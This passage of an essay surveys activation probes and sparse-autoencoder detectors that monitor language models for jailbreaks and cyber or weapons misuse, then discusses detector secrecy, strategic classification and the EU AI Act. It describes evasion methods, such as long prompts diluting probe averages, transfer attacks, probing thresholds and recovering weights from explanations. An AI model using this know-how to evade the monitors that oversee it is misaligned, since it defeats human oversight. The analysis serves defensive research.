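Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. The other candidates, which included logistic regression, XGBoost and small neural networks, used the raw activations. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

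The researchers then made the tasks harder by reducing the training data, making one class rare, or corrupting some labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. Eight further tests used prompts that differed from the training prompts, for example in language. In these tests, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

They also tried something close to the test that Marks considered fair, with a language model in place of a person. The model read the labels of eight features and ranked the features by relevance to the task. In a task about spotting the phrase "living room", one feature's label was "mentions of living rooms" and another's concerned materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUC on the altered prompts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. Nobody could edit an ordinary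 linear probe this way, because its inputs have no labels.

Tillman and Mossing got better results from SAEs on content moderation. For each feature, they took its strongest activation anywhere in a passage and trained a probe on those values. These SAE probes detected harassment and violence better than linear probes on the last token's activations, and ten features were enough for competitive results on harassment. A moderator could read a detector that short. But when the test passages differed from the training passages in language or format, the SAE probes did worse than the linear ones in two of four comparisons. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat their best probes.

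The strongest result in favour of SAEs comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers could train only on invented messages, but the detector had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. They ran each message through a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared several kinds of probe on its activations. The SAE probe lost less accuracy on real messages than any of the probes that used raw activations.

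Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differed from those of earlier studies. The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the changes in those studies, and Goodfire's SAE had fewer features for its size, which may have kept it from splitting concepts too finely. The detector also labelled individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, and the SAE probe did not beat the raw-activation probe on English text alone.

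This detector is harder to interpret than its labelled features suggest. Its final step is a random forest, so nobody can follow how the features combine into a verdict. Goodfire says the features are very interpretable but does not report the evidence. A conventional language model that Goodfire trained for the same task matched the SAE probe on one measure of recall and beat it on the other. The result also may not apply to misuse, because people who type their own address into a chat aren't trying to hide it.

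Newer studies have found narrower uses for SAEs. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors that need no harmful examples. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Convert a large set of safe texts into SAE features and sort the texts into clusters.
2. Keep the features that are most often active in the safe texts.
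3. For a new text, find the nearest cluster and add up how far each kept feature is from that cluster's average.
4. Flag the text if the total is too high.

On five models with at least eight billion parameters, this method had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on harmful examples. The gap was much larger at a false-positive rate of 5%, where the method caught 26% to 68% of harmful texts and the linear probe caught 91% to 96%.

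The method also confuses unfamiliar text with harmful text. When the researchers added harmless text of kinds absent from the training data, AUC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 on the six models tested, so on some models the detector did worse than guessing. They then adjusted the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the harmful texts and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. AUC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, slightly above the linear probe on four models and slightly below it on two. SAE features may therefore be most useful when a defender has only a few examples of a new threat.

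*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also found that detectors based on SAE features raise more false alarms on unfamiliar text. On familiar text, they separated the classes perfectly, with a false-positive rate of about 1%, but this rate rose to 3% on new content and 4% on sentences with a new form. A hand-written rule raised no false alarms, and flagging text only when both the rule and the SAE detector did so removed the detector's false alarms without missing any positive cases. Such a simple rule is unlikely to work as well on real requests for help with crimes.

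*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) proposes an explanation for failures on unfamiliar text. Linear probes and SAEs trained on texts that combine concept A with B, and B with C, can both fail on a text that combines A with C. In this artificial example, a slower method that searches for the best set of features for each text recovered the right concepts. Jailbreaks often combine familiar topics in new ways, so this weakness could cause probes and SAEs to miss them.

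SAEs have done better at changing a model's behaviour than at detecting misuse. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adjusting activations to make a model refuse jailbroken requests. Adjusting selected SAE features gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than adjusting the raw activations in all four models, including on types of jailbreak kept out of training. Good results often required changing tens to hundreds of features, so the method did not reduce jailbreaking to a few readable concepts.

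### Cheap access without readable features

Probes need little computing because they reuse the chatbot's own calculations, not because people can read their inputs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. An SAE probe needs extra computing to produce its readable features.

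Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini, Google's language model. Such requests are hard to recognise because defenders ask similar questions. For example, a student who asks how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 should not set off an alarm. The table shows results for four of the detectors. Weighted error combines results from nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary requests counting most.

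| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Selected nonlinear probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

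The first linear probe misses almost every long attack because it averages the scores of all tokens in the prompt, which hides a short harmful passage. If 50 harmful tokens score 8 each and the other 99,950 tokens score −1, the average is about −1, and the prompt passes. Using the highest moving average instead of the overall average finds the harmful passage, but it also gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off a false alarm.

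The selected probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. From the result it calculates a score vⱼ and an importance weight aⱼ for each token j, and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens:

score = max over windows of [ Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ ]

It does this with ten separate sets of scores and weights. This design lacks the linear probe's simple formula, and no input has a label. Its miss rate on short attacks was 5 percentage points lower than the averaging linear probe's, and it flagged fewer ordinary requests. That is roughly what defenders would lose by requiring a weighted sum in this test, though better training might have improved the linear probes.

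The selected probe performed comparably to the Gemini models reading the text, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The best arrangement used both. It allowed requests with very low probe scores, raised an alarm for very high scores, and sent only the cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide enough that the order could be different. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

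Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, also has two stages. A linear probe monitors every conversation for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If its score passes a threshold, a language model examines the conversation too, and the final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language-model score

Combining the probe with the language model helps because they tend to make more different mistakes than two language models do. The researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anyone. Of every million requests, it would have sent about 55,000 to the language model and blocked about 500. It needed about one fortieth as much computation as an earlier Anthropic system in which a language model checked everything.

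The evidence is weaker that it is also more robust. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They would have found about four if they had discovered them at the same rate as in Anthropic's previous generation of detectors, and about two at the rate for a two-stage system without a probe. One discovery is too few to show that it improves on either.

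Linear probes like Anthropic's can be valuable even though nobody can label their inputs. A rule requiring labelled features would exclude them, along with Google's selected probe. A rule requiring only a simple formula would allow Anthropic's probe but not the language model that supplies its inputs.

### A probe for cyber misuse

The newest study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), omits the second stage. Published in November after a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, it describes a probe for Beam, a language model by the company Reflection AI. The probe is a recurrent network, which updates a memory as it processes each token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of a conversation. It is a small black box, with about 350,000 adjustable numbers and no labelled inputs.

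The researchers trained the probe on about a million labelled parts of conversations, each covering one request, action or explanation. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. They set the threshold for each to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful parts and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless test conversations, which would be far too many for automatic blocking. In a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%.

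The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the labels for both training and testing came from the same process, in which a language model answers a series of questions about each part of a conversation. The probe could learn the patterns in those labels from a million examples, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and made one judgement per part. Specialised training could therefore explain much of the gap between them.

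The language models did better on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. At a stricter threshold, the probe caught 67.6% of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless security questions, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged only 0.13%. Kimi K3 and two other language models also had a slightly higher average detection rate than the probe across all thresholds with a false-positive rate below 10%.

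Running the probe on an extra graphics processor cut the amount of text Beam could generate by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a processor with Beam, the loss was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Alfano and colleagues did not test a linear probe or an SAE probe, so their results do not show how much detection a more readable design would lose.

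None of these detectors stops every attack. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Alfano and colleagues replayed an automated adversary's successful attacks to test Beam, and found that the probe would have cut the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the adversary had received no feedback from the probe, and an adversary that could test its prompts against the probe might have got more of them through.

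## What attackers gain from knowing the defence

An attacker who can test prompts against a probe learns how it behaves, even if its owner has published nothing about it. Detectors are therefore rarely completely secret. Disclosure helps attackers only to the extent that it gives them more than they could have found out anyway. How much it helps them doesn't depend on whether the owner can understand the detector.

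Cryptographers have faced a similar question since the nineteenth century. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) recounts that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Another was that the key must be easy to remember and change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle as "the enemy knows the system". It holds that a cipher's security should depend only on its key, and that designers should assume the enemy knows everything else.

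The principle concerns what designers should assume, so it doesn't require anyone to publish a design. The reason for it is that any secret may leak, so Petitcolas recommends keeping few secrets and making them easy to replace. An army that loses a key can issue a new one, but if its security depended on keeping the cipher's design secret, a leak would force it to invent and distribute another cipher.

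### What could serve as a detector's key

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. The researchers consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when attackers can't see inside the model. Defenders may keep a small amount of information secret, but it should generally be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system.

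Most parts of a detector fail at least one of these conditions. To replace the weights, the owner has to retrain the model, and a new model trained on the same data may share many of the old one's weaknesses. The list of features is even harder to replace, because designers choose features that separate harmful items from harmless ones. The alarm threshold is easy to change, but attackers can find it by submitting slightly different items and seeing which pass.

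Simple rules are especially easy to work out this way. The message filter in the first section, for example, adds points for a link to a newly registered domain and for a request for gift cards. A scammer could send three test messages to an account they control, one with only the link, one with only the request, and one with both. Only the last would be blocked, so the scammer would know to drop either the link or the request without learning how many points each adds.

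An approximate copy of the secret is also more useful against a detector than against a cipher. Decrypting a message with a slightly wrong key produces nonsense if the cipher is good. But an attacker with a rough copy of a detector can alter an item until it gets past the copy, then submit it to the real detector. The item often gets past the real one too, which researchers call transfer.

Some researchers have tried to give neural networks a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes an image classifier with such a key. The attacker may know the system's architecture, have its training data and observe its output for any image, but does not have the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds keys into the network, so that altered images that fool one copy don't fool a copy with a different key. However, an attacker with access to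 one copy can still use its inputs and outputs to design images that fool it. Different keys therefore stop one successful attack from working on every customer's system. They would help a payment processor less, because all its customers rely on the same central detector.

Random choices the system makes anew for each item meet both conditions. Attackers may know the odds, but the outcome doesn't exist until the item arrives. According to Carlini and colleagues, adding a fixed random number to every score would not work, because attackers could find it by comparing observed scores with expected ones.

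### The cost of revealing one fact

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measures what attackers gain from a very small disclosure. In its experiments, an attacker tries to make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. The attacker can't see or query the target, so they design the changes on a stand-in model of their own and submit the result once. The researchers regard this as the most realistic threat, because companies guard their models' weights and can limit the number of queries.

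The researchers used nine attacks and 181 models, 18 of which served as stand-ins. Some models were ordinary and others had a defence, such as adversarial training. The defender could disclose only whether its model had a defence.

On average, attacks worked better when the stand-in matched the target, so attackers have a reason to find out which kind of model they face. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, ordinary models mislabelled 6% of unaltered images. Attacks designed on ordinary stand-ins raised the error rate to 77%, while those designed on defended stand-ins raised it to 21–28%. Defended models mislabelled 12% of unaltered images, and attacks raised this to 15% when designed on ordinary stand-ins and 19–21% when designed on defended ones.

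The researchers treated this as a game in which the attacker picks a stand-in and the defender picks a model. For one attack, VNI-FGSM, on the larger ImageNet collection, the target's error rates in per cent were:

| Attacker's stand-in | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attacker wants the error to be high and the defender wants it to be low. If the defender always uses the defended model, the attacker will choose a defended stand-in and the error will be 36.41%. If the defender always uses the ordinary model, the error will be 58.16%. The defender can do slightly better by choosing at random, so that the attacker can't always match the choice. Let q be the chance that the defender uses the ordinary model. The expected error is then

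with an ordinary stand-in: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

with a defended stand-in: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

As q rises, the error with an ordinary stand-in goes up and the error with a defended one goes down. The attacker will use whichever is higher, so the defender should choose the q that makes them equal:

q = 6.40 / 29.72 = 21.5%

The error is then 36.07% with either stand-in. A defender that has to reveal its choice of model will pick the defended one and have an error of 36.41%, so disclosure raises the error by 0.34 percentage points, or about three more mistakes per thousand images.

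The researchers repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both collections. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. An attacker free to pick the best of the nine attacks gained 0.18 points from disclosure on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

Even the 0.34 points depend on how the game counts errors. The table's figures include the models' error on unaltered images, which is 24.22% for the ordinary models and 28.34% for the defended ones. The attack itself adds 33.94 or 10.62 points to the ordinary models' error, depending on the stand-in, but only 1.67 or 8.07 points to the defended models' error. If the game counted only this added error, the defended model would be better against both stand-ins, so the defender would always use it and lose nothing by revealing this.

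Attackers gained far more from being able to use a defended stand-in model at all. They raised the error by 12.58 points more on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points more on ImageNet than attackers who had only ordinary stand-ins. The researchers took the defended models from a public collection, where an attacker could also find them.

These findings don't estimate how much publishing a whole detector would help attackers. In the Android tests by Herzog and colleagues, additions chosen with full knowledge of the detector got much more malware past detectors without a monotone constraint, on average, than random additions did. Monotone detectors withstood both. Knowing everything about a detector can therefore help an attacker much more than knowing whether it has a defence.

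### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

In the open version of the image game, the defender had to commit to a single model. It could instead announce that it sends a random 21.5% of images to the ordinary model, while keeping secret which ones. An attacker could then work out the expected error for each stand-in, but would get 36.07% for both, so the announcement would not help.

This is an example of the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers games in which two players with exactly opposed interests each choose from a finite list of options. Let p be the chance that the attacker uses an ordinary stand-in, and V(p, q) the expected error. Then

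min over q of [ max over p of V(p, q) ] = max over p of [ min over q of V(p, q) ]

On the left, the defender announces its odds first and the attacker replies, while on the right the order is reversed. Both sides equal 36.07% in this game, so the defender loses nothing by announcing its odds. The 0.34-point loss comes from revealing the draw, or from not being allowed to randomise. The draw also works as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the defender makes a new one for every image and a leaked draw doesn't help the attacker with the next.

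The theorem assumes the attacker gets only the turns the game allows. In practice, an attacker may be able to submit the same item repeatedly and face a new random choice each time. Suppose an altered file fools one of two detectors, and the defender picks between them by tossing a coin. The file has a 50% chance of passing on the first attempt but a 97% chance of passing at least once in five. The defender would need to block the sender after the first alarm or limit resubmissions in some other way.

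### How secrecy can increase errors

Secrecy can also hurt the person who keeps the secret. The evidence comes from strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory about people who change their features to get a favourable decision. Loan applicants, for example, may open extra credit cards to improve their scores. In the standard model:

1. The decision-maker publishes a rule f that gives each set of features a value of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
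2. A person with features x switches to the features u that maximise f(u) − c(x, u), where c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so nobody spends more than 2. People who already pass, or for whom passing would cost too much, change nothing.
3. The decision-maker applies f to the new features. A decision is wrong if it differs from h(x), the decision that the person's original features deserve.

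Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if the decision-maker hides f. People then have to estimate it from decisions they have seen, and they respond to their estimate f̂. Write Δ_g(x) for the features that a person chooses when they believe the rule is g. The error rate is

err(f, g) = share of people for whom h(x) ≠ f(Δ_g(x))

and the cost of secrecy, which the researchers call the price of opacity, is

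price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

If this is positive, the decision-maker makes more mistakes with a secret rule than with a published one.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and only those whose real score is at least 50 will repay. Every applicant can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay. With a threshold of 50, the lender would accept people whose real scores were as low as 40, so it sets the threshold at 60 and publishes it. Applicants with real scores of 50 or more raise them to 60 if they need to, and those below 50 can't reach 60, so the lender accepts everyone who will repay and no one else.

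Now suppose the lender hides the threshold, and 200 of its 1,000 applicants have real scores spread evenly between 50 and 60. If everyone believes the threshold is 58, applicants below 58 raise their scores only to 58 and fail. Those between 58 and 60 think they already pass, so they change nothing and also fail. The lender rejects all 200, so a guess only two points too low raises its error rate from zero to 20%. If the applicants guess 62 instead, only the 40 between 50 and 52 fail, because they think the threshold is out of reach.

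Ghalme and colleagues prove that every applicant whose outcome changes under secrecy would have passed under the published rule and fails under the secret one. Each of these rejections is a new error if the applicant is qualified and corrects an error if not. Corrections can't outnumber the published rule's errors, so secrecy must raise the error rate if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. For example, if the published rule is wrong for 5% of people and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%, at most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections. At least 7 are new errors, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

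The researchers also simulated applicants using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a platform where people lend to each other. They treated the platform's risk scores as the correct answers and let applicants change six features, such as the amount they asked for. Secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. One simulated applicant would have received a loan without changing any features. Most of the applicant's neighbours in the platform's social network had been rejected, so the applicant drew the wrong lesson from them and made changes that led to rejection.

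These results assume that the lender keeps using a rule designed for well-informed applicants. If the lender in the example knew that everyone believed the threshold was 58, it could set the threshold at 58 and accept all 200 creditworthy applicants. It would wrongly accept only applicants with real scores between 48 and 50, who could also reach 58 but would not repay. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who can predict applicants' beliefs can learn a good rule for them, but they consider such knowledge less realistic. They also found cases in which the price of opacity was negative, meaning that secrecy helped.

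*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who keeps revising the rule as people arrive. People don't know the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor of the order of 1/(1 − γ) or k, depending on the circumstances, where k is the largest number of different profiles that people could alter to look the same. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

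The factor k arises because a secret rule makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn from mistakes. Under a published rule, people who know they will fail have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their real features. Under a secret rule, they may have changed their features in vain, and the profile the decision-maker sees could have started as any of k others. The result concerns worst cases for decision-makers who don't randomise. It also assumes that some published rule would classify everyone correctly, which is rarely true of fraud or malware.

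### Randomised rules and announced ranges

A decision-maker can take a middle course between full secrecy and full disclosure by publishing several rules and choosing one at random for each person. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) analyses this approach when the odds are also disclosed. Suppose passing is worth 2 to a person and there are two equally likely rules. Changing features to satisfy only one of them is then worth 1 on average. A person who would have to spend 1.5 on the change would make it to pass a single known rule, but not for a 50% chance of passing.

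The best random mix can't do worse than the best single rule, because using one rule every time is a possible mix. A mix of two rules does better when both are accurate but people need different changes to get past each. Geary and Gouk looked for such pairs among thousands of decision trees with nearly equal accuracy, which Semenova and colleagues call a Rashomon set. They compared mixes of two trees with the best single tree when simulated people tried to game both. Depending on how hard gaming was, mixing raised accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, by up to 13 percentage points on card-fraud data, 8 on consumer-credit data and 15 on housing data. Mixing made little difference when gaming was very easy or very hard, and using more than two trees added little.

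They also tested a single tree whose identity stayed secret. On the card-fraud data, it did at least as well as the published mix when people had seen few decisions, and on the other two datasets the early advantage of secrecy was larger. But the simulated people could pool what they saw, and within 100 card-fraud decisions they lowered the secret tree's accuracy below that of the published mix, even though 5% of the decisions they reported to each other were wrong. They started with a list of trees that the decision-maker might be using, so real fraudsters would probably need more decisions. Pooling didn't hurt the published mix, because past decisions don't reveal which tree will be drawn next.

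A defender could therefore publish two readable decision trees and the odds of using each, and keep secret only which one is drawn. This would meet demands for interpretable models and disclosure while making evasion harder than it is against a single published tree. Geary and Gouk acknowledge two drawbacks: people with the same features may get different decisions, and outsiders may need an audit to be sure that the decision-maker really chooses at random.

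*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) considers a decision-maker who announces a set or range of possible rules, without saying how likely each one is, and privately picks one. One example is an employer who says that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants who are good at only one must study the other or risk failing. In the model, people are so cautious that they change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set.

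On artificial data designed to illustrate the idea, a rule trained without regard to gaming was 62.9% accurate once people responded to it. A published rule that anticipated gaming reached 88.4%, while announcing two possible rules gave 94.5% and three gave 99.2%. On real employment records with simulated responses, accuracy rose as a regulator allowed more ambiguity, then levelled off, and the best amount was less than the maximum. Being vague about an existing rule quickly reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, so the decision-maker has to design the rule and the announced range together.

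The advantage of announcing a range of possible rules depends on how cautious people are and how little they can learn about the rule in use. The decision-maker picks one rule from the range and keeps it, so past decisions can reveal it. Geary and Gouk found that the advantage of this approach also disappeared once people could tell the possible rules apart. When gaming the system was easy, though, watching ordinary decisions wasn't enough to do this, and people had to probe the system deliberately.

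### Why attackers differ from loan applicants

In the lending example, secrecy caused errors because creditworthy applicants adapted to the wrong threshold. A malware detector, however, should reject all malware, even if its makers adapt it. If only harmful people adapt, every acceptance that secrecy turns into a rejection corrects a mistake, so the price of opacity can't be positive. If the 200 applicants with scores between 50 and 60 had all been fraudsters, publishing the threshold of 60 would have let them all through, while a mistaken belief that it was 58 would have stopped them all.

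Some honest people also adapt to detectors. A software company may change its installer so that antivirus products don't flag it, and a shop may reword its newsletter to keep it out of spam folders. If they have to guess what triggers an alarm, their wrong guesses cause false alarms. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger when many honest people must make an effort to pass, as in lending, than when nearly everyone who adapts is an attacker.

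The models also limit attackers in ways that real detectors may not. Each person in the models gets one decision and spends at most 2 on passing. A malware author can automatically generate thousands of altered files, and one success may make up for all the failures. Gaming the detector may then take so little effort that randomising between two rules no longer deters it.

Attackers have goals beyond making a model fail. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that adversarial training is unnecessarily conservative because it prepares a model for opponents who only want to make it fail, in any way possible. They instead train a model against every opponent whose goals the defender considers plausible. If the defender counts every possible goal as plausible, the method is the same as adversarial training. Their experiments indicate that even a little knowledge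 of an opponent's goals can be useful.

A malware author wants a malicious file to pass and usually gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless one. In the image game, however, every error counted as a success for the attacker. The typical attacker's goals fall between those of the saboteur in that game and those of the loan applicant, so neither kind of model gives a reliable estimate of how much disclosure would harm a team defending against malware or fraud.

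### What explanations give away

An organisation that publishes nothing about its detector still reveals its decisions, and sometimes the reasons for them. Outsiders can combine this information. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit score.

An explanation usually reveals more than a decision. A yes-or-no decision provides at most one bit of information. Suppose a bank reviews every payment above a secret limit, which could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. A fraudster who halves the range with each test payment needs ten decisions to find the limit. If the bank explains one review by saying that it checks payments over $640, the fraudster learns the limit from that explanation alone.

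Explanations that give a number for each feature can reveal the model itself. For a linear model, a common version of SHAP reports the contribution of feature j as

φⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight. Anyone who has the explanations for two payments can subtract one contribution from the other to find the weight:

wⱼ = (φⱼ − φ′ⱼ) / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

If the payment amount contributes 1.2 points to the score of a $900 payment and 0.4 points to that of a $500 payment, each extra $100 adds 0.2 points. The same two explanations reveal the weight of every other column in which the payments differ. An Explainable Boosting Machine would take longer to copy because it uses curves instead of fixed weights, but each explained payment shows one point on every curve. A group of fraudsters with many accounts could pool their explanations and trace the curves.

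Explanations of a black box reveal less, because they describe only how the model behaves near one item, but that may be all an attacker needs. A gradient map shows which small changes would lower the suspicion score fastest, and many white-box attacks use this information at each step. Withholding the map may only slow attackers down, since Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can recover hidden gradients by submitting many inputs and observing the labels. An explanation that doesn't match what the model did would reveal less, but it would also mislead the honest people who receive it.

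How much an explanation reveals also depends on who receives it. A bank can show its analysts the full list of points and tell the customer only that the account is new. The customer learns which feature mattered but not how much. A fraudster given the same reason still has to obtain an older account, but could change an unusual payment amount at the next attempt if that were the reason given.

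## What the law asks of defensive AI

The law partly determines how much a bank must tell a blocked customer and whether defenders have fewer models to choose from, which is the first premise of the handicap argument. The main EU and US rules on detectors require records, instructions for the people who run the system, human oversight, or reasons for anyone harmed by a decision, but none requires an interpretable model. Many detectors are exempt from some or all of these duties.

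### The EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the Act's closest provision to an interpretability requirement, these systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that buys a detector.

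Article 13 therefore concerns the model's output rather than its inner workings, and it protects the operator, not the public. A vendor could probably sell a detector that combines the votes of a thousand decision trees if the instructions explained what a score of 0.8 means, how often such alarms are wrong and when analysts should distrust them. Article 14, on human oversight, supports this reading because it calls for overseers to interpret the output with whatever interpretation tools are available, which leaves room for post-hoc explanations. Technical standards may eventually define the duty more precisely. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

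Other articles require high-risk systems to keep logs and to resist attackers who poison the training data or design inputs to fool the model. A vendor that chose an interpretable model for transparency could therefore break the Act if the model was easy to evade.

Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system has the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer does not have to explain the model itself. The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

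Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and three provisions keep most security and fraud detectors out of that class.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. If the contractor sells the same tool to a hospital, the Act applies to the hospital's version.

Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the list in May 2026. The law firm William Fry, in *High risk AI in financial services*, interprets them to mean that the exception applies if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Systems for detecting money laundering usually fall outside the list too, unless they are also used to assess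 credit.

**Cybersecurity.** Annex III also covers "safety components" of critical infrastructure. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, which the Austrian regulator RTR reproduces, says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies this to electricity grids. A system that watches the grid's communication networks and warns staff of intrusions is not high-risk, but one that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about shutdowns or power distribution is, although the same algorithm could do both jobs.

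### Where the exceptions stop

The fraud exception applies only to the credit entry. William Fry notes that risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance have no equivalent. Public benefits have none either. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a high-risk system that flags benefit applications that may be fraudulent. The system is high-risk even though a person then investigates, because a flag can delay or stop someone's payments.

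The agency could not easily avoid this by calling the flag a preliminary step. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would not treat giving a case a score as a narrow procedural task. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behaviour.

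The guidelines also distinguish private compliance from police work. An accounting firm that looks for money laundering to meet its legal obligations is acting on its own behalf, so its detector does not count as law-enforcement AI. That could change if the police asked the firm to help with a specific case.

Annex III includes some other kinds of detection:

- Schools' systems for spotting prohibited behaviour during tests are high-risk.
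- So are police systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. This might include a deepfake detector, although legislators removed an explicit reference to deepfakes from an earlier draft.
- Employers' systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour are high-risk as well. A tool that looks for employees stealing data might qualify, depending on how far a court would stretch the cybersecurity recital, which was written for infrastructure.

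Detectors built into other products are harder to classify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* warns that a system outside Annex III may still be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a train. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document applied this reasoning to some wireless devices.

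The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the AI Act so that a "safety function" must be meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A scanner that only protects the data on a phone probably has no such function. But the new definition (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) also covers components whose failure endangers health and safety, so a scanner that could shut down an insulin pump by mistake might still qualify if the pump also needs an outside safety assessment.

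### The new dates

No defender has to comply with Article 13 yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It delayed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

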